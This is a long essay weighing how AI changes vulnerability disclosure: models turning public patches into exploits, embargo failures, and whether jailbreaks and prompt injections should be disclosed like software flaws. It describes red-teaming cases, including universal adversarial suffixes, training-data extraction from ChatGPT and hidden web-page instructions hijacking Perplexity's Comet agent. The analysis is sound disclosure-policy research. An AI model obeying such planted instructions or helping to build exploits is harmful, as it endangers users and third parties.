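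The figure of 0.23 per cent is an average that includes thousands of flaws hardly anyone would bother to attack. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that flaws Google rates as high-risk make up 3 per cent of disclosures but 75 of the 141 flaws that attackers used. Roughly 4 per cent of high-risk flaws were therefore attacked. Part of the difference may arise because analysts raise a flaw's rating once they see attacks on it. Even so, the average offers little reassurance to someone who has found a serious flaw in a widely used product.

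The analysts warn against reading too much into any one month, since attackers use tens of flaws a month and one busy campaign can move the total. The security firm VulnCheck has a much higher count, with nearly 500 flaws with known attacks identified in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The large difference suggests that the two companies count by different rules, so each total is useful mainly when compared with the same company's earlier figures.

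VulnCheck and Google both examined whether flaws found by AI are more dangerous than others. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used 1.3 per cent of the AI-found flaws, the same rate as for other flaws. Google's analysts found that half of the flaws they attributed to AI would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the rest. They think this is largely because researchers point their AI systems at important software. They also describe a flaw that an AI research agent from the security company Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was using it within four days of public disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. The analysts call such cases an early indicator but do not claim a trend.

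The count is lower still for AI products. Google's analysts have recorded 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software since January 2025, more than 1,500 of them this year, and Help Net Security reports that attacks have been confirmed on only a handful. Two of the named cases were in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and one was in LiteLLM, which passes requests to models. As of the September report, the analysts had not seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. Most of the recorded flaws are in the ordinary software around a model. Attackers reach some of them through prompt injection, but the count does not include jailbreaks of the models themselves.

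### From a visible fix to an attack

Developers usually reveal something about a flaw when they fix it. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines tend to show where the mistake was. In an open-source project, the change may be visible for weeks before users receive the fixed version.

This used to matter less, because turning a code change into an exploit took skill and time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some older timings. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the fix. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed in 2023 took about two weeks. Of 25 patched flaws the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

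Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic then measured how quickly a language model could do the same work. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, the published code changes that fixed 18 flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The model had no internet access. It triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for 8 in about 12 hours. The first exploit took just under an hour, and Firefox users would not have received the fix for that flaw for another 18 days. The median wait for the 18 fixes was 19 days.

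The team also tested the model on 21 Windows fixes, giving it only the compiled program because Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code. The model triggered 18 of the flaws and built 8 complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. With its safeguards turned off, Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's public models, built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

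The Firefox test used the JavaScript component by itself, without the protections of the full browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues do not report how the model would have done without seeing the fixes. Their test therefore shows that a visible fix can be enough for an exploit, but it does not show how much the fix adds to what the model would have found by itself.

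Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, removed one of those limits in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). It tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August and that nobody can withdraw. The tests used six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Epoch gave the model only what was public when each version came out, including fixes for flaws still present in the version users were installing. The goal was a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

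GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions in an offline copy of the browser. Each success took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole project cost over $100,000, mostly for preparation and early trials, so the $1,000 figure applies to an attacker who already has a working set-up. For the most recent versions, the visible fix was not enough, and the model also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser and failed, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

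In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI estimates that GLM 5.3 is about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models were half a year earlier. A developer that limits access to its strongest model may therefore give defenders a few extra months.

Attackers have begun using AI agents to turn patches into working exploits. In November, Google's threat analysts and Mandiant described a server, left open to the internet, that was running a set of AI agents called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the system compared popular web applications before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and launched it. Google says this is the first time it has seen attackers automate the whole sequence with no human involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the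 data may not have come from the automated exploits.

The same Google report covers attacks in August on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that attackers appear to have used language models to develop and test the exploit and to choose targets, and that they were attacking on a large scale by the fourth day after publication. In both cases, the fix or the announcement came before the attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Mandiant still declined in March to call 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

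*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This precaution is now weaker, because Mozilla develops Firefox in the open and a capable model can work from the code change without the report. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping the fix private until it is ready to ship, and shipping it sooner. Firefox and Chrome now both update weekly, which is still slower than the two days the researchers' model needed.

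### How embargoes broke in 2026

An embargo can fail because someone else finds the same flaw, because someone who knows about it talks, or because an outsider works it out from a visible clue. The result looks the same to users, but the remedies differ. All three have happened this year.

In April, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported that an online shop's software let people complete purchases without paying. The maker told him he was the eleventh person to report the flaw in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, which retells his account, quotes a staff member as saying that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, a wave of nearly identical reports follows within days. Rescorla's argument for silence depended on such rediscovery being rare. This is only one flaw in one shop, and the eleven reports don't prove that an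 attacker also found it, but attackers probably have the same tools.

A more serious case involved the Linux operating system. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that gave an ordinary user complete control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. An AI scan had found the flaw in an hour, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. About a week later Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors to give them time to patch another flaw, Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

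Of this year's cases, Dirty Frag comes closest to a clear example of a flaw that became public before it was fixed, and the attacks came faster than in any of the patched cases. The people who found it may not have done so entirely independently. Copy Fail had been public for a week, and its publication may have led several people to look for similar mistakes in the same places. If so, the disclosure of Copy Fail helped to break the embargo on Dirty Frag. The Decoder does not say what led the other finders to look there.

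The PHP embargo of October failed because several people leaked the news. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and a researcher using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had found two critical flaws in it. The PHP Foundation warned selected recipients in advance so that they could prepare. One of the people who then posted about the flaws online was a self-employed consultant with no connection to any of the organisations involved, who wanted other PHP users to know that an urgent update was coming. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he later apologised and explained that his contact had told him there was no embargo, because her own contact had told her the same.

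The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day, but the software company Chainguard still released the fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had spoken to several researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not only Chainguard's customers. Nobody in this chain seems to have wanted to help attackers, but the requirement to keep the warning secret was lost as people passed it on. Google Project Zero cites this risk to explain why it tells only the maker.

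Inference is the newest of the three problems, at least at its present speed. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for discussion in a public repository. Willison (2026) quotes his report that his website began to receive probes for that kind of flaw within about ten minutes. He was used to having a few days, and releasing a fix within a week or two had been reasonable. Hostile probes are constant on the web, so the timing suggests a link to the fix but doesn't prove one. A probe also doesn't mean that an attack worked.

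His second observation is harder to explain away. He found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit before any public patch, knowing only roughly what the flaw was about. Schneier (2026) reproduces the passage in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. He concluded that open-source projects will have to change how they handle security reports. Anand had a similar result from a published fix. With a language model's help, he turned a patch for React, a widely used framework for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, whereas experienced engineers had needed days.

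These results raise doubts about limited disclosure. If a rough description is enough for an AI agent to find a flaw, a warning without technical details may reveal more than its author intends. How much it reveals depends on the wording. In its trial, Google Project Zero names only the maker, the product and the deadline, which is less information than Madhavapeddy's agents had.

The right remedy depends on how flaws become public early. Frequent rediscovery is a reason for a shorter embargo. Leaks are a reason to tell fewer people, although this leaves more people unprepared when the news comes out. If outsiders can infer a flaw from a visible fix, the project needs to change how it develops repairs, because neither a shorter embargo nor telling fewer people would prevent this.

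### What the PHP leak led to

The PHP case also suggests that exposure does not always lead to disaster. After the official patches came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to check each one. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that in the following days attackers scanned for vulnerable sites and tried many attacks, some of which succeeded against honeypots. But as of 26 October there was no convincing public evidence of a mass compromise, and the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities listed neither flaw.

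Hacktron's explanation is plausible, although the company sells security testing and has an interest in persuading people that such flaws are serious. An exploit that works on one PHP website has to be adapted to the next, which takes a skilled person or a very capable model. It can also be hard to make money from a break-in, and attackers risk prison. But five days is a short time to judge, since many websites take months to install a patch and attackers who had succeeded quietly would not have been detected yet.

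### Can these results be applied to jailbreaks?

A researcher with a jailbreak that works on three companies' models cannot tell from the software figures whether she has only days, or longer, before attackers can use it too.

Most of the software evidence comes from the attacked systems, when a company sees an intrusion on its own network or a honeypot records one. When someone uses a jailbreak, the only record may be a conversation on the model maker's servers, and any harm happens elsewhere, to people who cannot connect it to a prompt. If the jailbreak is used on an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no record that anyone else can see. A low count of known cases would therefore be much weaker evidence that misuse is rare for jailbreaks than for PHP.

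Outsiders also cannot inspect a change to a hosted model's safeguards. An attacker can still test the model and notice that an old technique has stopped working, but he learns far less from this than he would from corrected code. The main danger measured by Xiao and colleagues and by Ament and colleagues is therefore largely absent for hosted models. With open-weight models, the problem is instead that no fix reaches the copies people already have.

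Hacktron thinks that the PHP flaws did limited damage partly because attackers had to do fresh work for each target. A jailbreak published as a finished prompt can need no adaptation, which would make publishing it more harmful than publishing a typical software flaw. But one more published technique may change little for the two models in which FAR.AI found so many universal jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies them as xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

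Published jailbreaks can circulate for months and still work. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Over that year, people increasingly moved from discussion forums to websites that collect prompts, and 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five prompts worked about 95 per cent of the time on the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the period, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The study measured availability, however, and the researchers could not tell curious users from dangerous ones. The models they tested are now several generations old.

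Laboratory tests of newer models give mixed results. Cisco researchers tried to jailbreak open-weight models from several companies over the course of a conversation. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* reports success rates from about 26 per cent for a small Google model to 93 per cent for one from Mistral. But publicly available attacks do not always keep working on later models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 against public techniques for hijacking AI agents, a form of prompt injection, and never succeeded. This result is consistent with developers learning from published attacks, but the test does not establish why the model resisted.

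Reports of criminals using AI are now plentiful, but they are rarely evidence of harm from published jailbreaks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Such a report does not show how the attacker got the model to help, and there are several ways to do that without a jailbreak. Ament and colleagues told GLM 5.3 that its task was a security exercise and met no refusal from any provider. The operator of exploit_agent ran some models locally. Other criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and use the victims' access to AI models, at a cost of up to $1 million.

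The same uncertainty would apply to a report that a terrorist had consulted a chatbot. To blame a published jailbreak, an investigator would need to know that the person used that technique, that he got it from the publication, and that the model would otherwise have refused. The company's logs could show which technique he used, and his browsing history might show where he found it. To learn whether the model would otherwise have refused, the investigator would have to retest the version that was running that day.

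None of the jailbreak studies described here isolates the effect of publication. Mitra and Ransbotham's comparison is the closest model for a study that could. Researchers would need a set of similar jailbreaks, some published at once and others held back, and a count of how often people tried each one before and after. For hosted models, only the model makers could do the counting, because only they hold the conversations. They could search their logs for a technique that a finder had reported privately and, once it became public, publish the weekly totals without revealing anyone's prompts. If attempts were already common before publication, withholding the technique had provided very little protection.

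## How do researchers decide what to publish, and when?

Without counts like these, researchers have to guess how much harm a paper would do. Most who attack AI models choose an option between silence and full disclosure. They can delay the paper, tell every affected developer first, leave out the inputs that make the attack work, share those inputs only with people they trust, or wait until a defence is in place. Many combine several of these.

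### Between silence and full release

The simplest compromise is to publish everything after a delay. The maker gets time to fix the vulnerability but still has a reason to hurry, because the details will come out. Other researchers can then replicate the result. The finder mostly risks losing credit, since another group may publish the same idea while she waits.

A researcher can protect her claim to a discovery without revealing the details. For each software flaw its models find, Anthropic lists a cryptographic hash on a public dashboard. The hash is a string computed from the details of the flaw, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to recover them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches. The dashboard had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. A researcher could likewise publish the hash of a jailbreak in January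 and reveal the details in March to prove that she had written it down by January, though the hash wouldn't show that the jailbreak worked.

Telling every affected developer protects more people, but it takes more effort and makes a leak more likely. Of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, turns one form into a standard report that the finder can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download and send themselves. A researcher who found a jailbreak affecting three companies' models would spend less time writing reports, but the companies could still be slow to act.

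Large companies can more easily disclose vulnerabilities privately before publishing because they know whom to contact. Anthropic, for example, briefed academics and competing developers in confidence before it published its work in April 2024 on "many-shot jailbreaking", a technique that exploits a model's ability to read very long prompts.

A researcher who withholds the working inputs publishes an outline of the method, the success rates and perhaps some redacted examples. This keeps the attack from people who couldn't have developed it themselves, and the researcher still gets most of the credit. But it makes the result harder to replicate, more so for AI than for ordinary software. A company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so an outsider who fails to reproduce the result can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the company has fixed the flaw. The company is also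 under less pressure to fix the flaw, because it can dismiss a claim that nobody else can test. Researchers can partly solve these problems by also testing the method on an open-weight model, since that version stays available.

Sharing code or prompts only with vetted researchers still allows some replication. But somebody has to do the vetting, informal vetting favours people at well-known institutions, and one careless recipient can leak the material. Anthropic tried a similar restriction for software flaws in Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations used its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reports that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. Some had asked for confidentiality themselves, partly because they feared becoming targets. In May Anthropic let them share findings with outsiders, including the public, if they followed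 responsible-disclosure standards. Lawmakers and others had argued that the restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

When a flaw can be defended against, researchers protect users best by waiting to publish until the defence is in place. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had found a way to recover part of a hosted model's weights through ordinary queries, and they told OpenAI, Google and other companies they believed were affected. After OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder, the researchers published the method. At OpenAI's request, they left out one number describing the size of GPT-3.5, which made little difference to readers. For a flaw with no known defence, the same rule would mean never publishing and would give the maker no deadline.

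### What conferences require

Academic researchers also need to get their papers accepted, which gives conferences some influence over disclosure. Security conferences have more specific rules than other conferences. In its 2025 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors to report vulnerabilities to the makers of the affected systems in nearly every case. It considered a window of 45 to 90 days before publication ethical, citing CERT/CC for the 45 days and Google Project Zero for the 90, and accepted longer windows only in exceptional situations. Authors had to describe in detail the disclosure steps they had taken or planned, and the conference could reject a paper that raised serious ethical or legal concerns.

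Researchers didn't have to notify the maker before submitting a paper, so reviewers could read about a flaw before the company that had to fix it did.

The USENIX Security Symposium required its 2025 authors to discuss both ethics and open science, and it too could reject papers on ethical grounds. Under its open-science policy, authors share code and data by default and must justify anything they withhold, such as jailbreak prompts. This seems the right default, because reviewers can then judge whether the secrecy protects anyone or merely hides a weak result.

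NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, ask broader questions. NeurIPS authors fill in a checklist that covers whether they followed the conference's code of ethics, the possible harms of their work, and any safeguards on the release of high-risk models or data. Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review, and in rare cases the conference can reject the paper as a result. ICML requires an impact statement, but in 2025 it offered a stock sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. Neither conference set a deadline for notifying a maker.

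Reviewers can ask for an account of how the vulnerability was disclosed, and chairs can make acceptance depend on it, but neither can easily check whether a company received the report or how it replied. They also have little power over when the work becomes public. Authors can usually post a preprint before the review is finished, and if their paper is rejected, they can put it online the same day.

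In *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Harshini Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed 1,154 papers published at leading security conferences in 2024 and found that authors reported on ethics inconsistently. Responsible disclosure, which includes notifying the maker, was one of the topics authors covered most, but they seldom weighed harms against benefits. The review covers security research as a whole, and nobody seems to have made a similar count for papers that attack AI models, many of which first appear as preprints. Any claim about what AI researchers usually do therefore rests on individual cases.

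### Four disclosures

In June 2021 Nicholas Boucher, Ilia Shumailov, Ross Anderson and Nicolas Papernot posted *Bad Characters*, which showed that changes invisible to a human reader could make language systems misread text. The affected systems included commercial products from Microsoft and Google. The researchers reported the problem to the companies but, as Piao, Li and Woods recount in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), got little response. Most of the providers did not fix it at the time. The researchers released their code.

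Boucher and Anderson could soon compare this with their disclosure of Trojan Source, a related trick that hides malicious changes in program code. They told 19 suppliers of programming tools about it in July 2021 and published on 1 November, after a 99-day embargo. All 19 suppliers acknowledged the report, and nine committed to a patch. The two attacks were similar, so much of the difference in response was probably due to the recipients. Software suppliers had people and procedures for handling such reports, while most teams that built language models did not. Large AI companies have since set up reporting channels, although they do not all accept the same kinds of flaw.

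Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues followed the software custom almost exactly when they extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023. In July they found that a simple prompt could make the model abandon its normal behaviour and reproduce text it had memorised, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August, waited 90 days and published their findings, including the prompt, on 28 November. By then they had recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models in their study.

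Within days, reporters found that ChatGPT was warning users that such requests might break its terms. The researchers had expected OpenAI to be able to block the prompt, but they distinguished this from fixing the underlying vulnerability, the model's memorisation of its training data. A company can add a filter well within ninety days, but it needs much longer to build a new model that memorises less. OpenAI has since replaced the model several times, so the prompt itself is now obsolete.

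Andy Zou and colleagues gave less notice of a wider problem. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, posted on 27 July 2023, described an automatic method for finding strings of text that made a model answer a forbidden request when added to it. The researchers developed the strings on open-weight models and found that many also worked on hosted ones. The success rate was above 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 but about 2 per cent for Claude 2.

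The researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing, and warned readers that some examples might no longer work. The paper doesn't say when they told the companies. According to *Wired*, each company blocked the published strings, but none had found a way to block such attacks in general. The researchers withheld little and released their code. They argued that the method was straightforward, that similar ones had already been published and that any dedicated team would have found it. Their argument was reasonable for skilled attackers, but the code also helped people who could not have written it. Because the method ran on open-weight models, other researchers could also study the attack without any company's permission. The strings looked like gibberish, which made them easier to filter than persuasive prose. Companies have since added more filters to their models, but newer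 universal jailbreaks still get past some of them.

The most instructive case for prompt injection involves Comet, a web browser from the company Perplexity with a built-in AI agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that instructions hidden in a web page could take over the agent when a user asked it to summarise the page. The agent could then act inside other accounts where the user was logged in. Brave published this timeline:

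| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and ships a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | Brave's tests suggest that the flaw is fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, with a demonstration of the attack |
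| After publication | Further tests show the fix is still incomplete, and Brave reports it again |

Perplexity had 26 days to make a fix before Brave published, and Brave believed the flaw was gone. In ordinary software, a tester can often confirm a repair by reading the corrected code. Brave could only try more attacks, and their failure did not show that the next one would fail. Publishing later would have helped only if somebody had kept testing in the meantime. Brave also stood to gain commercially from embarrassing a competitor, but it notified Perplexity repeatedly and corrected its own post.

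It would be safer for a finder in Brave's position to assume that "fixed" covers only the attacks she has tried, and to leave out details that would help someone vary them. But readers who use the browser would then find the danger less convincing.

### When an AI company is the finder

AI companies now report large numbers of flaws in other people's software. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws. It had not yet reported most of what its models found, because human review could not keep up. The models had produced almost 38,000 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged about 94 per cent to be real.

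Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026, shortened the time the company gives makers to fix these flaws. Anthropic argued that the old 90-day deadline was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that two finders seldom discover the same bug. Models can now help with fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing different finders discover the same bug more often. OpenAI, by contrast, commits to no deadline. The table draws on Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

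| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 90 days for reports made in 2026; from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others | None; it usually publishes only with the maker's consent |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | It may publish without consent |
| The maker needs longer | 14 more days if it is making progress, and longer for unusually difficult repairs | No fixed limit |
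| The maker does not reply | From 2027, it aims to tell an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | It may tell a coordinator, a government agency or the public |
| After a patch | From 2027, it generally waits 30 days before giving full technical details | No set waiting period |

In both cases the maker normally hears first. OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected product and, if so, alerts its own teams. That is sensible, but it gives OpenAI a head start over other users.

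Google Project Zero is also shortening its disclosure deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the team now publishes details 90 days after its report whether or not a fix exists, and no longer allows an additional 30 days for users to install a patch. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The IEEE symposium's upper figure of 90 days, which came from Project Zero, will then be three times the team's own deadline.

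Project Zero does not vary its deadline by severity, arguing that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. Anthropic's rule fits the earlier worked example better, because a more serious flaw raises the daily harm *a*, which favours a shorter deadline.

But the 30-day deadline did better in that example partly because the maker worked faster under it. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic says it will send a suggested patch where it can and agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports. Its own count of fixes is not encouraging, though it includes recent reports that maintainers have had little time to address. If maintainers can't work any faster,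 a shorter deadline mostly makes more flaws public before they are fixed.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping even the longer deadline. In June the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication, with another 168 due within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The delay may well have spared users some attacks, but it also makes the next deadline less believable.

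OpenAI's approach avoids that embarrassment but again allows vulnerabilities to be kept secret indefinitely, which deadlines were meant to prevent. OpenAI reserves the right to publish if the maker is unlikely to act or has not been diligent, but a maker cannot plan around those conditions, and OpenAI says nobody may rely on the policy.

For critical flaws that affect many products at once, OpenAI proposed a fuller process in October. It drew on the two months it spent with PHP's maintainers and other companies, preparing fixes and protections for the flaws in that language. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

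1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get early notice. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, or a security firm might write a filter against the attack.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the fix and the plan for publication are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
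5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance and keep helping people install it.

OpenAI would choose early recipients by how many people their role lets them protect, how long they need to prepare and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers have the final say. Each recipient would get only what its job requires, which could range from signs of an attack to look for in network logs to a working exploit. A leak, an attack, a public fix that reveals the flaw or a stalled repair would be reasons to reconsider the timetable.

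This is limited disclosure with several levels of access, and it resembles CERT/CC's practice of briefing trusted parties more than Project Zero's rule of telling only the maker. Large hosting companies and governments would learn of a flaw well before someone running a small website. There is a good case for telling them first when one company can protect thousands of sites, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. OpenAI is asking how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and how long the window should be.

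The PHP flaws are also a fair test of the two companies' timetables. The response took about two months. Under Anthropic's 2027 rules, a critical flaw would get 30 days, or 44 with the usual extension, unless Anthropic made an exception for a difficult repair or a problem that affected many projects. The PHP maintainers would probably have needed such an exception. Yet OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* acknowledges that the security company Wiz independently discovered both flaws, which supports Anthropic's point that a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long. Both companies leave room for judgement here, but under Anthropic's rules the software's maker must ask for more time, while OpenAI must decide to override a maker that wants it.

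Maintainers decide when to release a fix, but they cannot stop a finder from publishing first. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), however, tells them that they decide the timeline.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these rules for flaws in other people's software. Neither policy sets a deadline for the company when an outsider reports a jailbreak in one of its own models.

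## What do AI companies allow people who report flaws to say?

Anyone who reports a flaw to an AI company usually has to accept the company's terms, if it has published any. Those terms affect whether the company will consider the report and whether the person who reported the flaw may ever discuss the flaw publicly.

Piao and colleagues looked for the vulnerability-reporting terms of 264 companies drawn from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. The companies ranged from developers of the largest models to sellers of coding assistants and data tools. For each one, the researchers searched the web, the main bug bounty platforms and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts. They found policies for 168 companies and no reporting channel for the other 96, or 36 per cent. About 40 per cent of the 264 ran a bug bounty and 16 per cent accepted reports without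 paying for them. Another 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

The researchers used the headings in each policy to sort its text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the AI passages in those policies into 422 pieces and labelled each by theme. Two of them first labelled the same 100 pieces separately and agreed closely, with a score of 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. One of them then labelled the rest.

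| Element present in the policy | Policies that mention AI (48) | Other policies (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on disclosure | 56% | 50% |
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| Commitments such as a response time | 65% | 31% |
| Rules for testing | 73% | 39% |

Nearly half of the policies had no section on disclosure, even among companies that had thought about AI. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to publish it has to ask those companies what they allow, or guess. Safe-harbour clauses were much more common in policies that mention AI, probably because companies with detailed policies are more likely to cover AI as well. The count does not show how much protection each clause offers, and a company's promise has limited legal force.

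### Which flaws companies accept

Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaw. These are some of the results, with percentages calculated from the counts:

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
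| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from small samples. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, so one company changing its policy would move the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages, and it suggests that companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own intellectual property.

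Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted to see a measurable effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five, including Meta, said such flaws are hard to reproduce. Four considered the risk low. Two said they could not patch the flaw, and OpenAI said model problems are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

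A finder can answer the objection about reproducibility by reporting how often the technique works over many attempts. Google's main reason for excluding jailbreaks, that they affect only the user's own session, is less convincing, because when a jailbroken model helps someone plan an attack, the people in danger are outside that session. Google's reason would matter if the danger were that one customer might read another's files.

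How a finder describes a flaw can affect whether a company accepts it. Piao and colleagues found that companies were most likely to accept flaws defined by the security rule they break, whatever the technique. Someone who tricks a model into revealing another customer's files would therefore do better to report it as a data leak than as a jailbreak. This doesn't help the researcher with the three-company jailbreak, which produces only a forbidden answer.

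Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 they call proactive address AI flaws in some way. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports, and some publish testing guides or run separate AI programmes. Another 29 only add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, direct AI problems to an unpaid channel such as a web form or email address. Another 103 companies are restrictive, nearly all because they have no reporting channel, though seven explicitly refuse AI reports.

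The largest group, 115 companies, has a way to report flaws but does not mention AI. Some of these companies would probably accept an AI report anyway. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, for example, but the company has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Another 49 companies use bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include AI categories. The 18 per cent figure therefore measures how many companies give clear guidance, and more may accept AI reports in practice.

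Of the 33 bounty programs that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less, so pay does not explain the gaps.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a public database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably contains too many embarrassing public failures and too few break-ins that drew little attention. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems and share data with outside researchers, though they do not ask companies to pay bounties for all of them.

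Companies have been changing their terms quickly. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI provisions since 2018, about 70 per cent of them in 2023 and 2024. Tripadvisor was the first company in the sample to mention AI, in 2018, and did so to exclude it. The study covers policies only up to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both since changed how they handle jailbreaks.

### One report for several companies

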